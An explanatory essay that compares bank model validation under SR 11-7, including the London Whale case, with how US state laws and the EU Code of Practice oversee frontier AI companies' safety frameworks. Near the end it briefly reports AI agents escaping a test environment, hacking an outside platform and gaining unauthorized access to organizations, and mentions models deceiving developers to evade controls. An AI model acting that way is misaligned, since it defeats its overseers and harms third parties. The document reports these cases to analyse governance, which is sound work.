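# Does AI safety governance risk becoming a compliance ritual, as bank model risk management did?

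## What is model risk management, and when does oversight become a ritual?

Model risk management is the work a bank does to find and limit harm from models that are wrong or wrongly used. Banks use models to decide who gets a credit card, value loans and trades, and work out how much capital to hold. In April 2011 two US regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, set out how they expected banks to document, check and control those models. Critics have since argued that much of the resulting work came to serve bank examiners more than safety. Companies that build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) now publish their own safety documents, and the same could happen to their oversight.

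### How a credit score works, and how it goes wrong

The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) defines a model as a method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn input data into quantitative estimates. A credit score is a simple example. To build one, the developer sorts past accounts with known outcomes into good and bad, where bad might mean a payment 90 days late or a debt the lender has written off. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures US bank deposits and examines banks, describes a typical sample in *Scoring and Modeling* (2024, text from 2007), a chapter of its manual for examiners. The sample has at least 1,000 good accounts, 1,000 bad ones and about 750 rejected applicants. Nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have behaved, so the developer has to make assumptions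 about them.

The developer starts with what may be hundreds of facts about each person and picks the few that best separate good accounts from bad, such as past payments, current debt and time at the present address. Each answer earns points, which add up to the score. The bank then sets a cut-off and lends to people at or above it. FICO scores, the best-known US version, rank people by how likely they are to fall seriously behind in the next 24 months. Classic FICO scores run from 300 to 850.

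Ranking borrowers by risk is easier than predicting how many of them will default. A credit score can rank borrowers correctly and still be far off about the default rate at each score level. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2021), a handbook for examiners, treats accuracy in ranking and accuracy in predicting default rates as separate.

A model can do harm in two ways. One is by being wrong. On March 17, 2022, Equifax, one of the three main US credit bureaus, changed some code on the server that calculated scores. The server then calculated facts that depended on dates, such as whether someone had ever been 60 days late on a credit card, from a fixed date instead of the current one. The error lasted until April 8. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Consent Order* (2025) gives Equifax's own estimate that more than 600,000 people received scores at least 10 points too low, including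 139,000 whose scores were at least 25 points too low. Thousands may have got worse credit terms. Equifax accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings. The scoring formulas hadn't changed, but their inputs were wrong, which the 2011 guidance also counts as model error.

The other kind of harm comes from using a sound model outside the conditions it was built for. The OCC (1997) reported that its examiners had found banks applying scores to products, groups of applicants and regions the scores weren't developed for, without checking that they still worked. A bank can also do this without noticing, when conditions change after the model is built.

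Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009), in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, showed how that happened with US subprime mortgages. They fitted a default model to loans from 1997 to 2000, using credit scores and other facts that a lender can put on a form, and tested it on loans from 2001 onward. It predicted too few defaults, and the shortfall grew as lenders sold more of their loans to investors. Rajan and colleagues attribute this to lenders' incentives. A lender that keeps a loan has reason to learn things the form leaves out, such as whether the applicant's job is shaky or the appraiser inflated the value of the house. When lenders sell loans at prices based on the form, they stop asking, so the same credit score comes to mean a riskier borrower. Falling house prices explain some of the error, but about half of it remained after the researchers accounted for them and kept re-estimating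 the model on newer loans. As a check, they built a model on early loans with little paperwork and tested it on loans from 1999 and 2000, before selling had become so common, and its errors averaged about zero.

### Who checks what under SR 11-7

Bankers call the 2011 guidance SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve letter that accompanied it. It divides the work among several groups. The business unit that uses a model owns it and is responsible for its performance. The developers document its purpose, theory, data and known limits in enough detail for someone unfamiliar with the model to understand it. People who did not build the model, do not use it and have no stake in the result then validate it, which means checking that it works as intended and that its limits are known. Risk-control staff manage validation and have the authority to restrict a model's use. Internal auditors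 check whether the validators did their work properly and on time, and whether they had any reason to withhold bad news, but do not repeat the validation. The board has ultimate responsibility.

Bank examiners are supervisors, meaning public officials with continuing access to a firm and discretion to demand changes. The FDIC says, "Examiners do not validate models." Instead, they test the bank's validation by reading selected parts of it. They can run simple checks, such as comparing late payments at each level of the score, but much of what they see is the bank's own documentation of its checks.

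The first of the three parts of validation under SR 11-7 is an assessment of conceptual soundness, in which the validator examines the model's design. For a credit score, the validator checks whether the sample resembles the people who will apply, whether the chosen facts make sense as predictors, and how far the score moves when an input changes slightly. The second part, ongoing monitoring, starts once the bank puts the model to use. Staff confirm that the incoming data are right and that nobody has changed the code without approval, and they compare the score with another one, such as a credit bureau's. They also track overrides, the cases where a loan officer ignores the score. If officers often override the score, or if overriding it leads to better results, the model probably needs work.

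Outcomes analysis compares a model's predictions with what actually happened. Its best-known form is back-testing, which tests the model on data from a period not used to build it. A model that forecasts 24 months ahead takes two years to back-test in full, so the Federal Reserve and OCC want early-warning measures in the meantime, without treating them as a substitute for back-testing. Comparing the model's predictions with another model's can be done even sooner, but it cannot show which is right.

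The Federal Reserve's covering letter, *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), calls for reviewing every model at least once a year. If validators find significant deficiencies, the two agencies expect the bank not to use the model, or to use it only under very tight limits, until the deficiencies are fixed. If they can't be fixed, the bank should reject the model.

The central idea in model risk management is effective challenge, which means critical review by people with the incentive, competence and influence to get a model changed. The agencies kept this idea when they replaced SR 11-7 in April 2026 with the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. A validator whose bonus depends on a product launch lacks the incentive. One who cannot follow the mathematics will miss important errors, and one whom the head of lending can ignore may find errors but fail to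 get them fixed. The people who use a model cannot replace validators, because a manager will dispute a model that costs the business money but leave alone one that makes the business look good.

Validators' incentives and competence are hard to judge from outside, and an organization chart can overstate their influence. The Federal Reserve and OCC suggested that a record of cases in which validation led the bank to change a model, or how it used one, is better evidence of influence.

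### The frontier AI counterparts

Since 2023, AI companies have been publishing safety frameworks, which are policies on which AI capabilities a company treats as dangerous and what it will do about them. Twelve companies had one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organization that tests AI models. METR found that nine of the twelve set capability thresholds. One of Anthropic's is the point at which a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use a biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapon. Nine of the twelve also gave conditions for halting a release.

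An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, usually before release. A system card is the report a company publishes with a new model, describing the model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. A risk report is a periodic document giving the company's overall assessment of the risk from its models. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In a third-party audit, an outside body examines whether the company's safety claims are accurate and its practices are sound.

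| In a bank | In a frontier AI company |
|---|---|
| Model risk policy | Safety framework |
| Developers and model owners | Research and product teams |
| Independent validators | No fixed equivalent; developers often run the evaluations themselves |
| Validation report | System card, sometimes a safety case |
| Report to the board on overall model risk | Risk report |
| Outcomes analysis | No established equivalent |
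| Internal audit | Third-party audit, where there is one |
| Examiner | No equivalent in the United States |

AI companies have a counterpart for nearly every document in the bank system, but for rather fewer of the people. The counterparts match only loosely. For instance, internal auditors are employees who can come back every month, while an outside auditor sees only what the contract or the law allows.

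### A test for ritual

A compliance ritual is oversight work that satisfies a requirement but could not change a decision about the risk. Oversight is substantive, by contrast, if it meets three conditions:

- The review can come out badly.
- Its finding bears on the actual risk.
- A bad finding changes what the company or bank does.

The first condition uses the word "can" because a good model should pass its review, so a clean result is no evidence of ritual. The condition depends on whether anyone could have said beforehand which result would be a failure. For an AI evaluation, that means asking what score would have delayed the release. The second condition rules out reviews that are strict about the wrong thing. A validator may reject half the files because the template is out of date and never learn whether the loans are going bad. The third condition concerns influence and is often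 the hardest to check, since a company rarely announces the decisions it would have made without a review.

Two invented reports show the difference. Suppose a bank has used the same credit-card score for five years, with a cut-off of 640. Three years ago it also began taking applications through a shopping website. The score is due for validation, and two validators independently write reports on it.

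The checklist report runs to 80 pages. The validator goes through every heading in the bank's policy, confirms that the developers described their data and method, and repeats their original test on the accounts they held out while building the model. The score ranks those accounts well because they are the same accounts it ranked well five years ago. The validator records a missing signature and an outdated list of data fields. After the model owner corrects the document, the validator rates the model satisfactory.

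The default-rate report is 12 pages long. Before looking at any results, its writer agreed with the risk-control staff that the bank would restrict the use of the score in any score band where actual defaults were more than a quarter above the prediction. The writer then collected every account old enough to have a full 24-month record.

| Score | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|
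| 640–659 | 6.0% | 9.6% |
| 660–699 | 4.0% | 4.3% |
| 700 and above | 1.5% | 1.4% |

The model failed in the lowest band, where the limit was 7.5%. Half of the 10,000 accounts in that band had come through the website, and 13% of those defaulted, compared with 6.2% of the others. The risk-control staff now bar the bank from approving website applicants in that band on the score alone until the developers have recalibrated the model.

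The checklist report fails the test on every count. Rerunning an old test on old accounts was very unlikely to produce a new result, the sample included no website customers, and only the paperwork changed afterward. Even a new ranking test might have missed the problem, since the bands in the table are still in the right order. The default-rate report passes, and it would have passed even if every band had come in under the limit and the bank had changed nothing.

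A competent review can easily become a ritual too, if the bank routinely avoids acting on the findings. Suppose the head of the card business objects that the website brings in a third of new customers, and the risk-control staff grant a six-month exception, then another, as they do whenever a finding would reduce sales. The validator's numbers are as good as before, and the bank has learned something true about its borrowers, but it still lends to website applicants at 640.

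## Did bank model validation turn into a ritual, and how?

Critics of bank validation think real validators write reports like the 80-page one fairly often. One detailed critique is *The Art of Running Model Validation in a Bank* (2022), written by Subrahmanyam OV and Surabhi Kashyap, two consultants at the accounting and advisory firm EY, and published by the Global Association of Risk Professionals. They argue that banks are gradually reducing validation to "an annual ritual". They think SR 11-7 was a step in the right direction, and they blame the way banks have complied with it.

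### What the consultants saw

Banks tend to give their validators a handbook that lists the checks and tests to run and the thresholds a model has to reach. Developers learn what is in it. Subrahmanyam and Kashyap report that developers then build models to meet the listed standards, and that a model can meet them and still have serious problems.

This could happen with a credit score. Suppose the handbook requires the score to rank a set of held-out accounts with a certain accuracy. A developer whose first attempt falls short can try other combinations of facts about the borrowers until one meets the requirement on those accounts. If that takes 40 attempts, the one that passes probably does so partly by luck, and it will do worse on next year's applicants. The developer may not think of this as cheating, and a validator who reruns the test will get the same passing number.

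Developers can prepare for a review when they know the threshold and every test, and have the data for each test. The fixed threshold alone isn't the problem, since the default-rate report on the invented credit-card score used one too. The consultants want validators to run tests that developers can't foresee. A bank can do that and still decide beforehand what counts as failure. For instance, it could set a limit on default rates and let the validator choose which groups of customers to check, without telling the developer.

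The consultants also complain that in some cases the aim is "an exceptionally voluminous validation report to fulfil the regulators", and that validators avoid giving developers significant findings because there is no time for the rework. Long reports take hours to write that could have gone into testing, and a manager with 200 pages to read in an afternoon is likely to miss the one paragraph that matters. But long reports look thorough to someone who can't judge the analysis, which is presumably why banks keep producing them.

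The problems validators report are often superficial. Subrahmanyam and Kashyap describe findings about inaccurate documents and badly structured code crowding out more serious ones, especially for models that the bank needs to satisfy regulators. Paperwork findings are easier for both the developer and the validator. The developer can't dispute that a signature is missing and can fix it in a day, and the validator can show that the review found something. If the validator writes that the model underestimates losses when house prices fall, the developer will argue, the fix may take months, and the bank may have to hold more capital. If a bank counts corrected documents in its record of changes made after validation, the record will look good even where validators have no influence.

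Validators also have little time. Developers typically spend four to six months on a model of medium complexity, according to the consultants, while leaders at several banks expect validation to take two to three weeks for a lower-tier model and six weeks for a higher-tier one. Banks assign tiers by how much depends on a model, how complex it is and how closely it is tied to other models. Some of the difference is reasonable, because checking a model should take less time than building it. But a validator with two weeks will struggle to learn how the business works and will probably rely on the standard tests.

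Reviewing every model every year makes the shortage worse as banks add models. Suppose a bank has 500 models and each annual review takes one validator three weeks. The reviews take 1,500 weeks of work a year, or about 33 full-time validators. If the bank adds 300 models and hires no more validators, each review gets less than two weeks. The consultants would prefer that banks review a sample of their models and spend longer on each.

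Validators tend to rely on the developer's own tests when a model is complex, as machine-learning models are, or when it comes from a vendor that doesn't reveal how it works. They also change jobs often, so whoever reviews a model this year may know nothing about last year's argument over it.

Finally, the consultants doubt that validators are independent, because the heads of validation often have a financial stake in the bank and depend on the business units whose models they review. Subrahmanyam and Kashyap describe a growing concern with making the bank look good, and say that senior managers often override findings with their own judgment. This is the most serious criticism, because more time and better tests would do little to help if managers can ignore the validator.

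The consultants offer little evidence. They rely on their experience with clients, name no bank, and don't say how many banks they have seen these problems at. Their one appeal to outcomes is that predictive models failed across the board during the Covid pandemic, after validators had approved them all. That is limited evidence of poor validation, because in 2020 governments closed much of the economy and then sent people money, and developers had no data on anything like it. Even an excellent validator would probably have approved most of those models in 2019. The consultants don't discuss how quickly validators restricted the models once they had stopped working, which would be better evidence. They also recommend that regulators appoint independent auditors and consultants to check banks' validation, work that EY could sell.

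Bankers have made a similar complaint. In *Regulatory blitz weakening model risk management, say banks*, the trade publication Risk.net quoted one as saying, "There is a tremendous focus on form and not much focus on substance." The banker described people producing many reports and a lot of documentation. Regulators in the US and Europe were then pushing banks to formalize their model risk management, and smaller banks were struggling to keep up. Some of the paperwork may therefore have come from documenting practices for the first time, and it ought to decrease once the files exist. The EY paper suggests that the problem outlasted the first round of documentation, at least among the authors' clients.

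### Why honest people drift toward paperwork

Validation can become a ritual even if everyone involved is honest. Bank examiners work largely from the bank's own documents. They can spot a missing document without any special knowledge of the model, and the bank can't dispute that it's missing. To tell that an analysis is shallow, they have to understand the model, think of the test that the validator should have run, and perhaps run it. So examiners will criticize missing documents more often than shallow analysis, even if they care more about the analysis. Bank managers want fewer criticisms, and they tell their validators so.

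Some arithmetic shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose a validator has 100 hours, or about two to three weeks, to review a model that has one serious flaw and one gap in its documentation. Every 20 hours of work on the documents halves the chance that the gap survives the review, and every 20 hours of analysis halves the chance that the flaw does. An examiner later notices a surviving gap 80% of the time but a surviving flaw only 5% of the time.

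If the validator spends *d* hours on documents and *a* hours on analysis, the expected number of criticisms from the examiner is

0.8 × 0.5^(*d*/20) + 0.05 × 0.5^(*a*/20).

| Hours on documents | Hours on analysis | Chance the gap survives | Chance the flaw survives | Criticisms per 100 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 70 | 35% | 9% | 28.7 |
| 50 | 50 | 18% | 18% | 15.0 |
| 70 | 30 | 9% | 35% | 8.8 |
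| 90 | 10 | 4% | 71% | 7.1 |
| 100 | 0 | 3% | 100% | 7.5 |

A validator who wants as few criticisms as possible will spend 90 hours on documents and 10 on analysis, and will miss the flaw 71% of the time. If a missed flaw costs the bank four times as much as a missed documentation gap, the best split for the bank is 30 hours on documents and 70 on analysis, which lowers the chance of missing the flaw to 9%. But a validator who worked that way would draw about four times as many criticisms, and would look worse to anyone who counted them.

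Even with 140 hours instead of 100, a validator with the same examiner will spend 110 on documents and 30 on analysis, and the flaw will still survive 35% of the time. The bank could get the same result from the original 100 hours if the examiner noticed surviving flaws 20% of the time instead of 5%. Economists call this a multitasking problem. When a person has two tasks and others can easily judge only one, rewards and penalties pull effort toward that one.

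The numbers are invented, and the example leaves out some motives for careful review. Many validators take pride in finding flaws, and a bank that loses money on a bad model has reason to want good analysis. But losses provide slow and unreliable feedback. They may come years after the review, when the validator has moved to another job, and a validator with a complete file can show that the review followed the procedure. An examiner's criticism comes sooner and is tied to a named person.

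### The London Whale

The best-known case of a bank approving a bad model after SR 11-7 is JPMorgan Chase's "London Whale", named for a trader in London whose bets were big enough to move the market. The trader worked for the Chief Investment Office (CIO), which invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. The CIO held a portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to default. It measured risk partly by value-at-risk (VaR), the most it expected to lose on 95 out of 100 trading days.

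Two investigations cover the case at length. A task force of JPMorgan's managers reported in January 2013, and a board committee agreed with the substance of its findings, according to JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2013). The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published a 300-page report in March, with about 600 pages of exhibits.

In January 2012, the CIO's growing positions pushed the whole bank over its VaR limit of $125 million. Executives raised the limit to $140 million until the end of the month. JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012), a set of slides from that July, acknowledged that the bank had done so in anticipation of a new VaR model for the CIO. People in the CIO thought the old model overstated their risk and expected the new one to produce a much lower VaR.

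Bank model validation did turn into a ritual. The bank's Model Review Group approved the new model at the end of January, nine months after SR 11-7 came out. The CIO's VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million solely because the method of measurement had changed.

The task force found that the person who built the model worked for the CIO and had never built a VaR model before. The model ran on Excel spreadsheets, and staff copied data by hand from one to the next. Project Finance International pointed out in *JPMorgan flaws should ring alarms everywhere* that nobody had properly checked the formulas and some of the numbers entered by hand were out of date. Someone in another part of the bank spotted an error in the CIO's VaR calculation.

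One simple error was that the spreadsheet divided the change in a rate by the sum of its old and new values, when the developer had meant to divide by their average. If a rate rises from 100 to 110, dividing the change by the average (105) gives 9.5%, but dividing by the sum (210) gives 4.8%. Each movement the formula calculated therefore looked half as large as it should have, and smaller price movements produce a lower VaR. The task force thought the error had probably reduced the CIO's VaR but couldn't say exactly how much.

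The Model Review Group described the spreadsheet calculation as "error prone" and asked the CIO to automate it, but approved the model before that was done. It also did only limited back-testing, because the CIO said it lacked the data for more. The CIO had pressed for a quick approval, and the task force found some evidence that this pressure led the reviewers to speed up their work and may have made them more willing to overlook the operational problems. The CIO never automated the calculation, and the approval stood until May.

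In the meantime the CIO's traders used the extra room under their VaR limit. By the Senate subcommittee's count, the portfolio grew from $51 billion to $157 billion in the first three months of 2012, measured by the net face value of its contracts. Other measures did show the danger. The CIO exceeded its risk limits more than 330 times in the first four months of the year. Early in the year a different risk model estimated that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion over 12 months, but a senior risk manager in the CIO dismissed the result as "garbage". The OCC received notice of limit breaches and of the new VaR model but did not follow up at the time.

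On May 10 JPMorgan announced large losses and went back to the old VaR model. The bank had initially reported a first-quarter VaR of $67 million for the CIO, but the old model gave $129 million, as GlobalCapital noted in *Trust is the first casualty of VaR*. The portfolio eventually lost about $6.2 billion, close to the estimate that the risk manager had dismissed. Regulators' fines added about $1 billion.

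The case fits the EY consultants' account only in part, though people often cite it as an example of validation done as a formality. SR 11-7 was too new for years of examinations to have worn validators down. The reviewers' main finding, which they put in writing, was also a real weakness in how the bank calculated its risk, not a missing signature. The review failed because the finding didn't change what the bank did. Contrary to SR 11-7, the reviewers let the CIO use the model first and fix it later, and nobody made sure the CIO fixed it.

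The handbook and the long report don't explain this. A simpler explanation is that the CIO badly wanted the model, and approving it with a list of things to fix let the reviewers record their objection without having to win an argument. Conditional approval can be sensible if the model loses its approval when the fixes aren't made by the deadline. Otherwise, the reviewers have no leverage once the model is in use.

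It's also far from certain that a correct VaR figure would have prevented the losses. When the old model showed a breach in January, executives raised the limit. The CIO didn't believe the other risk model's estimate, which turned out to be nearly right. (Similarly, the year before Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, its managers changed an assumption in an interest-rate model that was showing too much risk.) Better validation would have removed one excuse for building up the portfolio, but the people in charge would still have had to act on the correct figure.

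The Senate subcommittee suspected that JPMorgan had misled regulators and investors about the portfolio. In a policy brief for the Levy Economics Institute, the economist Jan Kregel thought it more likely that the bank had grown so large and complex that its managers had no clear idea of the portfolio's real condition. Kregel's explanation is more discouraging for anyone hoping to fix validation, because a bank can replace managers who lie, but another report won't do much for managers who can't keep track of the information they already receive.

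JPMorgan's board asked for more systematic reports to its risk committee on model approvals, significant model risk and breaches of important limits. It also accepted that the bank should need the committee's agreement to hire or fire its chief risk officer. The second change seems more likely to have helped in January 2012, since the reviewers had already documented the problem.

### How far did the slide go?

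People who say validation has become a ritual have reasons to exaggerate. Bankers who complain about paperwork want less of it, and consultants benefit when banks think their validation needs fixing. But these critics also read far more validation reports than anyone else who is free to talk about them. Their testimony is good evidence that the problem exists, but we can't rely on it to judge how common the problem is.

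Validation at many large banks was probably no better before SR 11-7, although the charge that it turned into a ritual implies that it was. A handful of validators approved models, sometimes without asking what the bank used them for, as Risk.net reported in *US model risk rules put lions back in their cages*. Traders often controlled the models they used, and disputes over model risk were seldom escalated, according to another Risk.net article, *The beginning of the end for footloose modelling*. Under these conditions, Wall Street came to rely on the Gaussian copula, a formula for estimating how likely many loans or bonds are to default together, to price trillions of dollars of securities before the 2008 crisis. Risk.net concluded that the US guidance had drawbacks but was a step toward better management of model risk.

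A bank can have much more real scrutiny of its models than it had in 2007 and also much more useless paperwork. A validator who spends two weeks on a standard list of tests will miss a lot, but will at least learn that the model exists and what the bank uses it for.

*Euro regulators may look to cull internal credit risk models*, a Risk.net article, reports that European supervisors doubted banks could properly maintain and validate their credit risk models, and considered using a multi-year review to reduce the number of models. Its sources were people familiar with the supervisors' thinking. Bankers, by contrast, complained of too much work. We would expect both complaints if validators spent most of their time on paperwork. But the supervisors' worry would make just as much sense if banks were simply doing too little validation, so it can't settle which side is right.

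In a 2026 Risk.net study of 44 banks, banks complained that they were using scarce staff to validate models of limited importance (*Lower-risk models face excessive reviews, banks say*). Their model risk teams were also taking on more AI work without more resources. This fits the EY consultants' picture of stretched validators, but other results fit it less well. Validation before a model went into use was strong, but even some large lenders handled later breaches ad hoc. Many banks also had no documented plan for what to do if one of their most important models failed, although such a document would have been useful. The weakness is similar to JPMorgan's in 2012, when reviewers noticed the problem before approval and nobody dealt with it afterward.

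The reaction when US regulators replaced SR 11-7 in April 2026 also hints that banks saw the old system as more than a ritual. Most banks in the study expected American supervisors to ease off, but the new guidance got a mixed reception, according to Risk.net's *Model risk managers see growing regulatory divergence*. If banks had thought the old system was only a ritual, they would presumably have been glad to see it go. This evidence is weak, since a bank may dislike a new rule simply because it has just finished adapting to the old one, and the people who answer questions about model risk management usually work in it.

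A researcher could measure how far validation became a ritual by taking a random sample of validation reports from several banks, counting how many findings concerned the model itself and how many only its documents, and checking what each bank did about them. Nobody seems to have published such a study. Banks don't release their validation reports, and examiners have to keep what they read confidential. The available evidence makes it likely that some banks let part of their validation turn into ritual, but it can't show whether most did.

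## What must AI companies write down, and who checks it?

AI companies increasingly have to publish their safety documents, which banks don't have to do with their validation reports. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier AI safety, and the EU has rules for companies that offer frontier models there. All four expect a company to write a safety framework and follow it. They differ much more in how anyone would find out that a company hadn't followed its framework.

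### Four sets of rules

*California SB 53* (2025), the oldest of the state laws, has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers above certain levels of revenue and computing power. These developers must publish a safety framework covering ten topics, including how they decide that a model is dangerous, what safeguards they then apply, how they prevent theft of the model and how they use outside assessors. With each new model, they must also publish a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk and the results, which they can do in a system card. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months.

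New York's governor signed the final version of the state legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* on March 27, 2026, as the law firm Wiley reported in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act follows California's text closely, but a company has to describe "in detail" how it handles each topic. It also has 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California. A new office will administer the act and can write further rules. It belongs to the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises New York's banks.

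Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, with the first state law to require independent audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, usually called SB 315, again repeats much of California's text. From January 1, 2028, a large developer will also have to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the act.

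In Europe, the AI Act sets general duties for companies with the most advanced models. The details are in the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues. Signing the Code is voluntary. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), METR's guide for staff at AI companies, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI as having signed the safety chapter and Meta as not having signed. A company that doesn't sign must still satisfy the Act, which it might do by comparing its own measures with the Code's. It can also expect more questions from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules.

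| | What the company must write | What it must test | Who outside checks | What can follow from failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Safety framework, report with each new model, summaries of internal risk, incident reports | Whatever its framework promises | Nobody routinely, though the state reviews incident reports | Up to $1 million per violation, if the attorney general sues |
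| New York RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | The same, with a more detailed framework and faster incident reports | Whatever its framework promises | Nobody routinely, though the new office can add reporting rules | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one |
| Illinois SB 315, framework and audits from January 1, 2028 | The same as California, with faster incident reports and a published audit | Whatever its framework promises | An independent auditor, once a year | The same as New York |
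| EU Code of Practice | Safety framework, report justifying each release, incident reports | Four named risks, and how well the safeguards work | Outside evaluators, with exceptions; the AI Office receives the full reports | Demands for information or access, recall of the model, or a fine of up to 3% of global revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The state laws leave testing almost entirely to the company. It must describe how it assesses dangerous capabilities and publish a summary of its findings. But no state requires a specific test or sets a result that would stop a release, so a company whose framework promises little testing is required to do little.

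The Code is much more specific. A signatory must test for four risks: helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, helping them carry out large cyberattacks, manipulating people on a large scale, and escaping human control. The testers must try as hard to get dangerous help from the model as a realistic attacker would. They should have suitable access to the model, including a version with few or no safeguards where appropriate. Under the Code, 20 working days is enough time for most tests. The company then reports all relevant results to the AI Office, with at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test. An official can read those examples and judge whether the company scored them sensibly, which a summary wouldn't allow.

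Outside evaluators must normally run tests as well. A company can skip this if it shows that the new model is no more dangerous than one already assessed as safe, or if it looked for qualified evaluators early and couldn't find any.

### One promise, from the statute to a breach

Suppose a company promises in its framework that before it releases any model with strong hacking abilities, outside testers will have 20 working days to attack the model's safeguards. A competitor then announces a launch, the company brings its own launch forward, and the testers get nine days.

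California's SB 53 requires an AI company to comply with its own safety framework, and Kodama and Chen note that each failure can cost the company up to $1 million. The company has to publish the framework on its website, but no official has to approve it or even read it.

On release day the company publishes its system card. SB 53 requires the company to describe the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, and it writes that independent experts tested the safeguards before release. This is true, and a reader who compares the card with the framework will see only that the card omits the number of days. The attorney general might argue that the statement is misleading because it leaves out the shortfall. The company could reply that it made the statement in good faith and that the statement was reasonable in the circumstances, which the law accepts as a defense.

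The testers know what happened, but they have probably signed a confidentiality agreement, and SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees. The company's own safety staff also know, and one of them could tell the attorney general. If nobody reports the breach, it may stay hidden unless the model later causes harm and someone investigates.

The company may be able to weaken its promise instead of breaking it, because it can change its framework at any time as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Under that wording, it could apparently shorten the testing period, release the model the next day and announce the change three weeks later. Outsiders would still learn that the company had weakened its promise, but only after people had started using the model.

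New York's act doesn't require companies to report testing times, but the state's new office could, which would make the breach easier to find. In Illinois, the auditor could ask for the testers' contract, compare the dates with the framework, and report the nine days as a material deviation. That might happen many months after the release, because the audit is annual. The company must publish the report within 30 days of receiving it but may first remove trade secrets and security details, and the state receives the same redacted copy. The act doesn't require the company to adopt the auditor's recommendations, but the attorney general could still use the reported deviation to sue.

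A signatory of the EU Code has to tell the AI Office what access and resources it gave its outside evaluators. The office normally receives this report by the day the model is released, with redactions only where national security law requires them. An official could therefore learn about the nine days from the report, without needing an auditor or a whistleblower, provided the company wrote it honestly and the official read it closely.

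### Can California find out?

Critics of SB 53 say it has no systematic way to verify that companies comply, and the act's text supports them. The Office of Emergency Services must review reports of serious incidents, but the act doesn't require any official to compare frameworks and system cards with what companies actually do. *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), from the law firm Cooley, describes the Illinois audit as a move from transparency to verification.

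A defender of SB 53 can point to its penalties, incident reports and whistleblower protection. Penalties give companies a reason to make accurate statements, and lawyers will read a system card more carefully if a misleading sentence could lead to a lawsuit. But a fine deters a company only if the attorney general is likely to learn of the violation, and the fines are small. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million, the maximum fine for one violation, in less than half an hour. The maximum EU fine for the same company would be $600 million. Several violations would cost more in California, and the bad publicity might cost more than the fine, but neither is likely to matter much if the violations go undiscovered.

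Incident reports reach the state even if nobody is looking for a breach, but SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Three of its four categories require that a death, injury or catastrophe has happened. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

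Two incidents from the summer of 2026 show how much this could leave out. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarizes Euronews's reporting on both. If nobody was hurt, California's duty to report would probably depend on whether the model deceived its developer and what the developer designed the test to provoke. The EU Code, by contrast, requires signatories to report serious security breaches, including cyberattacks, within five days.

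Whistleblower protection seems the strongest part of the reply, because employees can see breaches that don't appear in a published document. SB 53 protects staff who manage the risk of serious incidents if they reasonably believe that the company has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial danger to the public. These staff can go to the attorney general or federal authorities. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers also need an anonymous internal channel, and must give monthly updates to the person who raised the concern. Kodama and Chen add that an older California law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation, so a product manager who learned about the nine days would have some protection.

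Even so, someone has to be willing to risk a career to report the problem, and people are more likely to do that for a lie than for a compromise they helped to make. JPMorgan's reviewers knew that the CIO's spreadsheet was prone to error and approved the model anyway. Staff who had agreed to nine days of testing, perhaps with a plan to finish the rest after release, would be in much the same position. An auditor who had no part in that decision would be more likely to report the incomplete testing.

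### Standards that companies write for themselves

An auditor in Illinois will compare a company's conduct with the law and with the company's own framework. In Illinois, as in California and New York, the law sets the topics the framework must cover, but the company decides what to promise on each. A state can therefore fine a company for breaking a strict promise, but not a competitor that acted the same way and never made the promise.

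Letting companies write these standards makes sense partly because their staff know more than legislators about how the models behave, which tests give useful results and which safeguards fail. Models also change quickly. If a state had written a list of hacking tests into law in 2025, companies might now be running tests that every new model passes easily, and the legislature would have to amend the law to replace them. A company can change its framework in a week, and all three state laws require it to review the framework at least once a year.

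SB 53 also built on promises that companies had already made. California's legislators noted that the major developers were voluntarily publishing frameworks, though not all reported enough. Making those promises enforceable was much quicker than agreeing on a common standard. It also gave companies a reason to think harder before abandoning them, because a company that weakens its framework now has to publish a justification that journalists, customers and its own employees can read.

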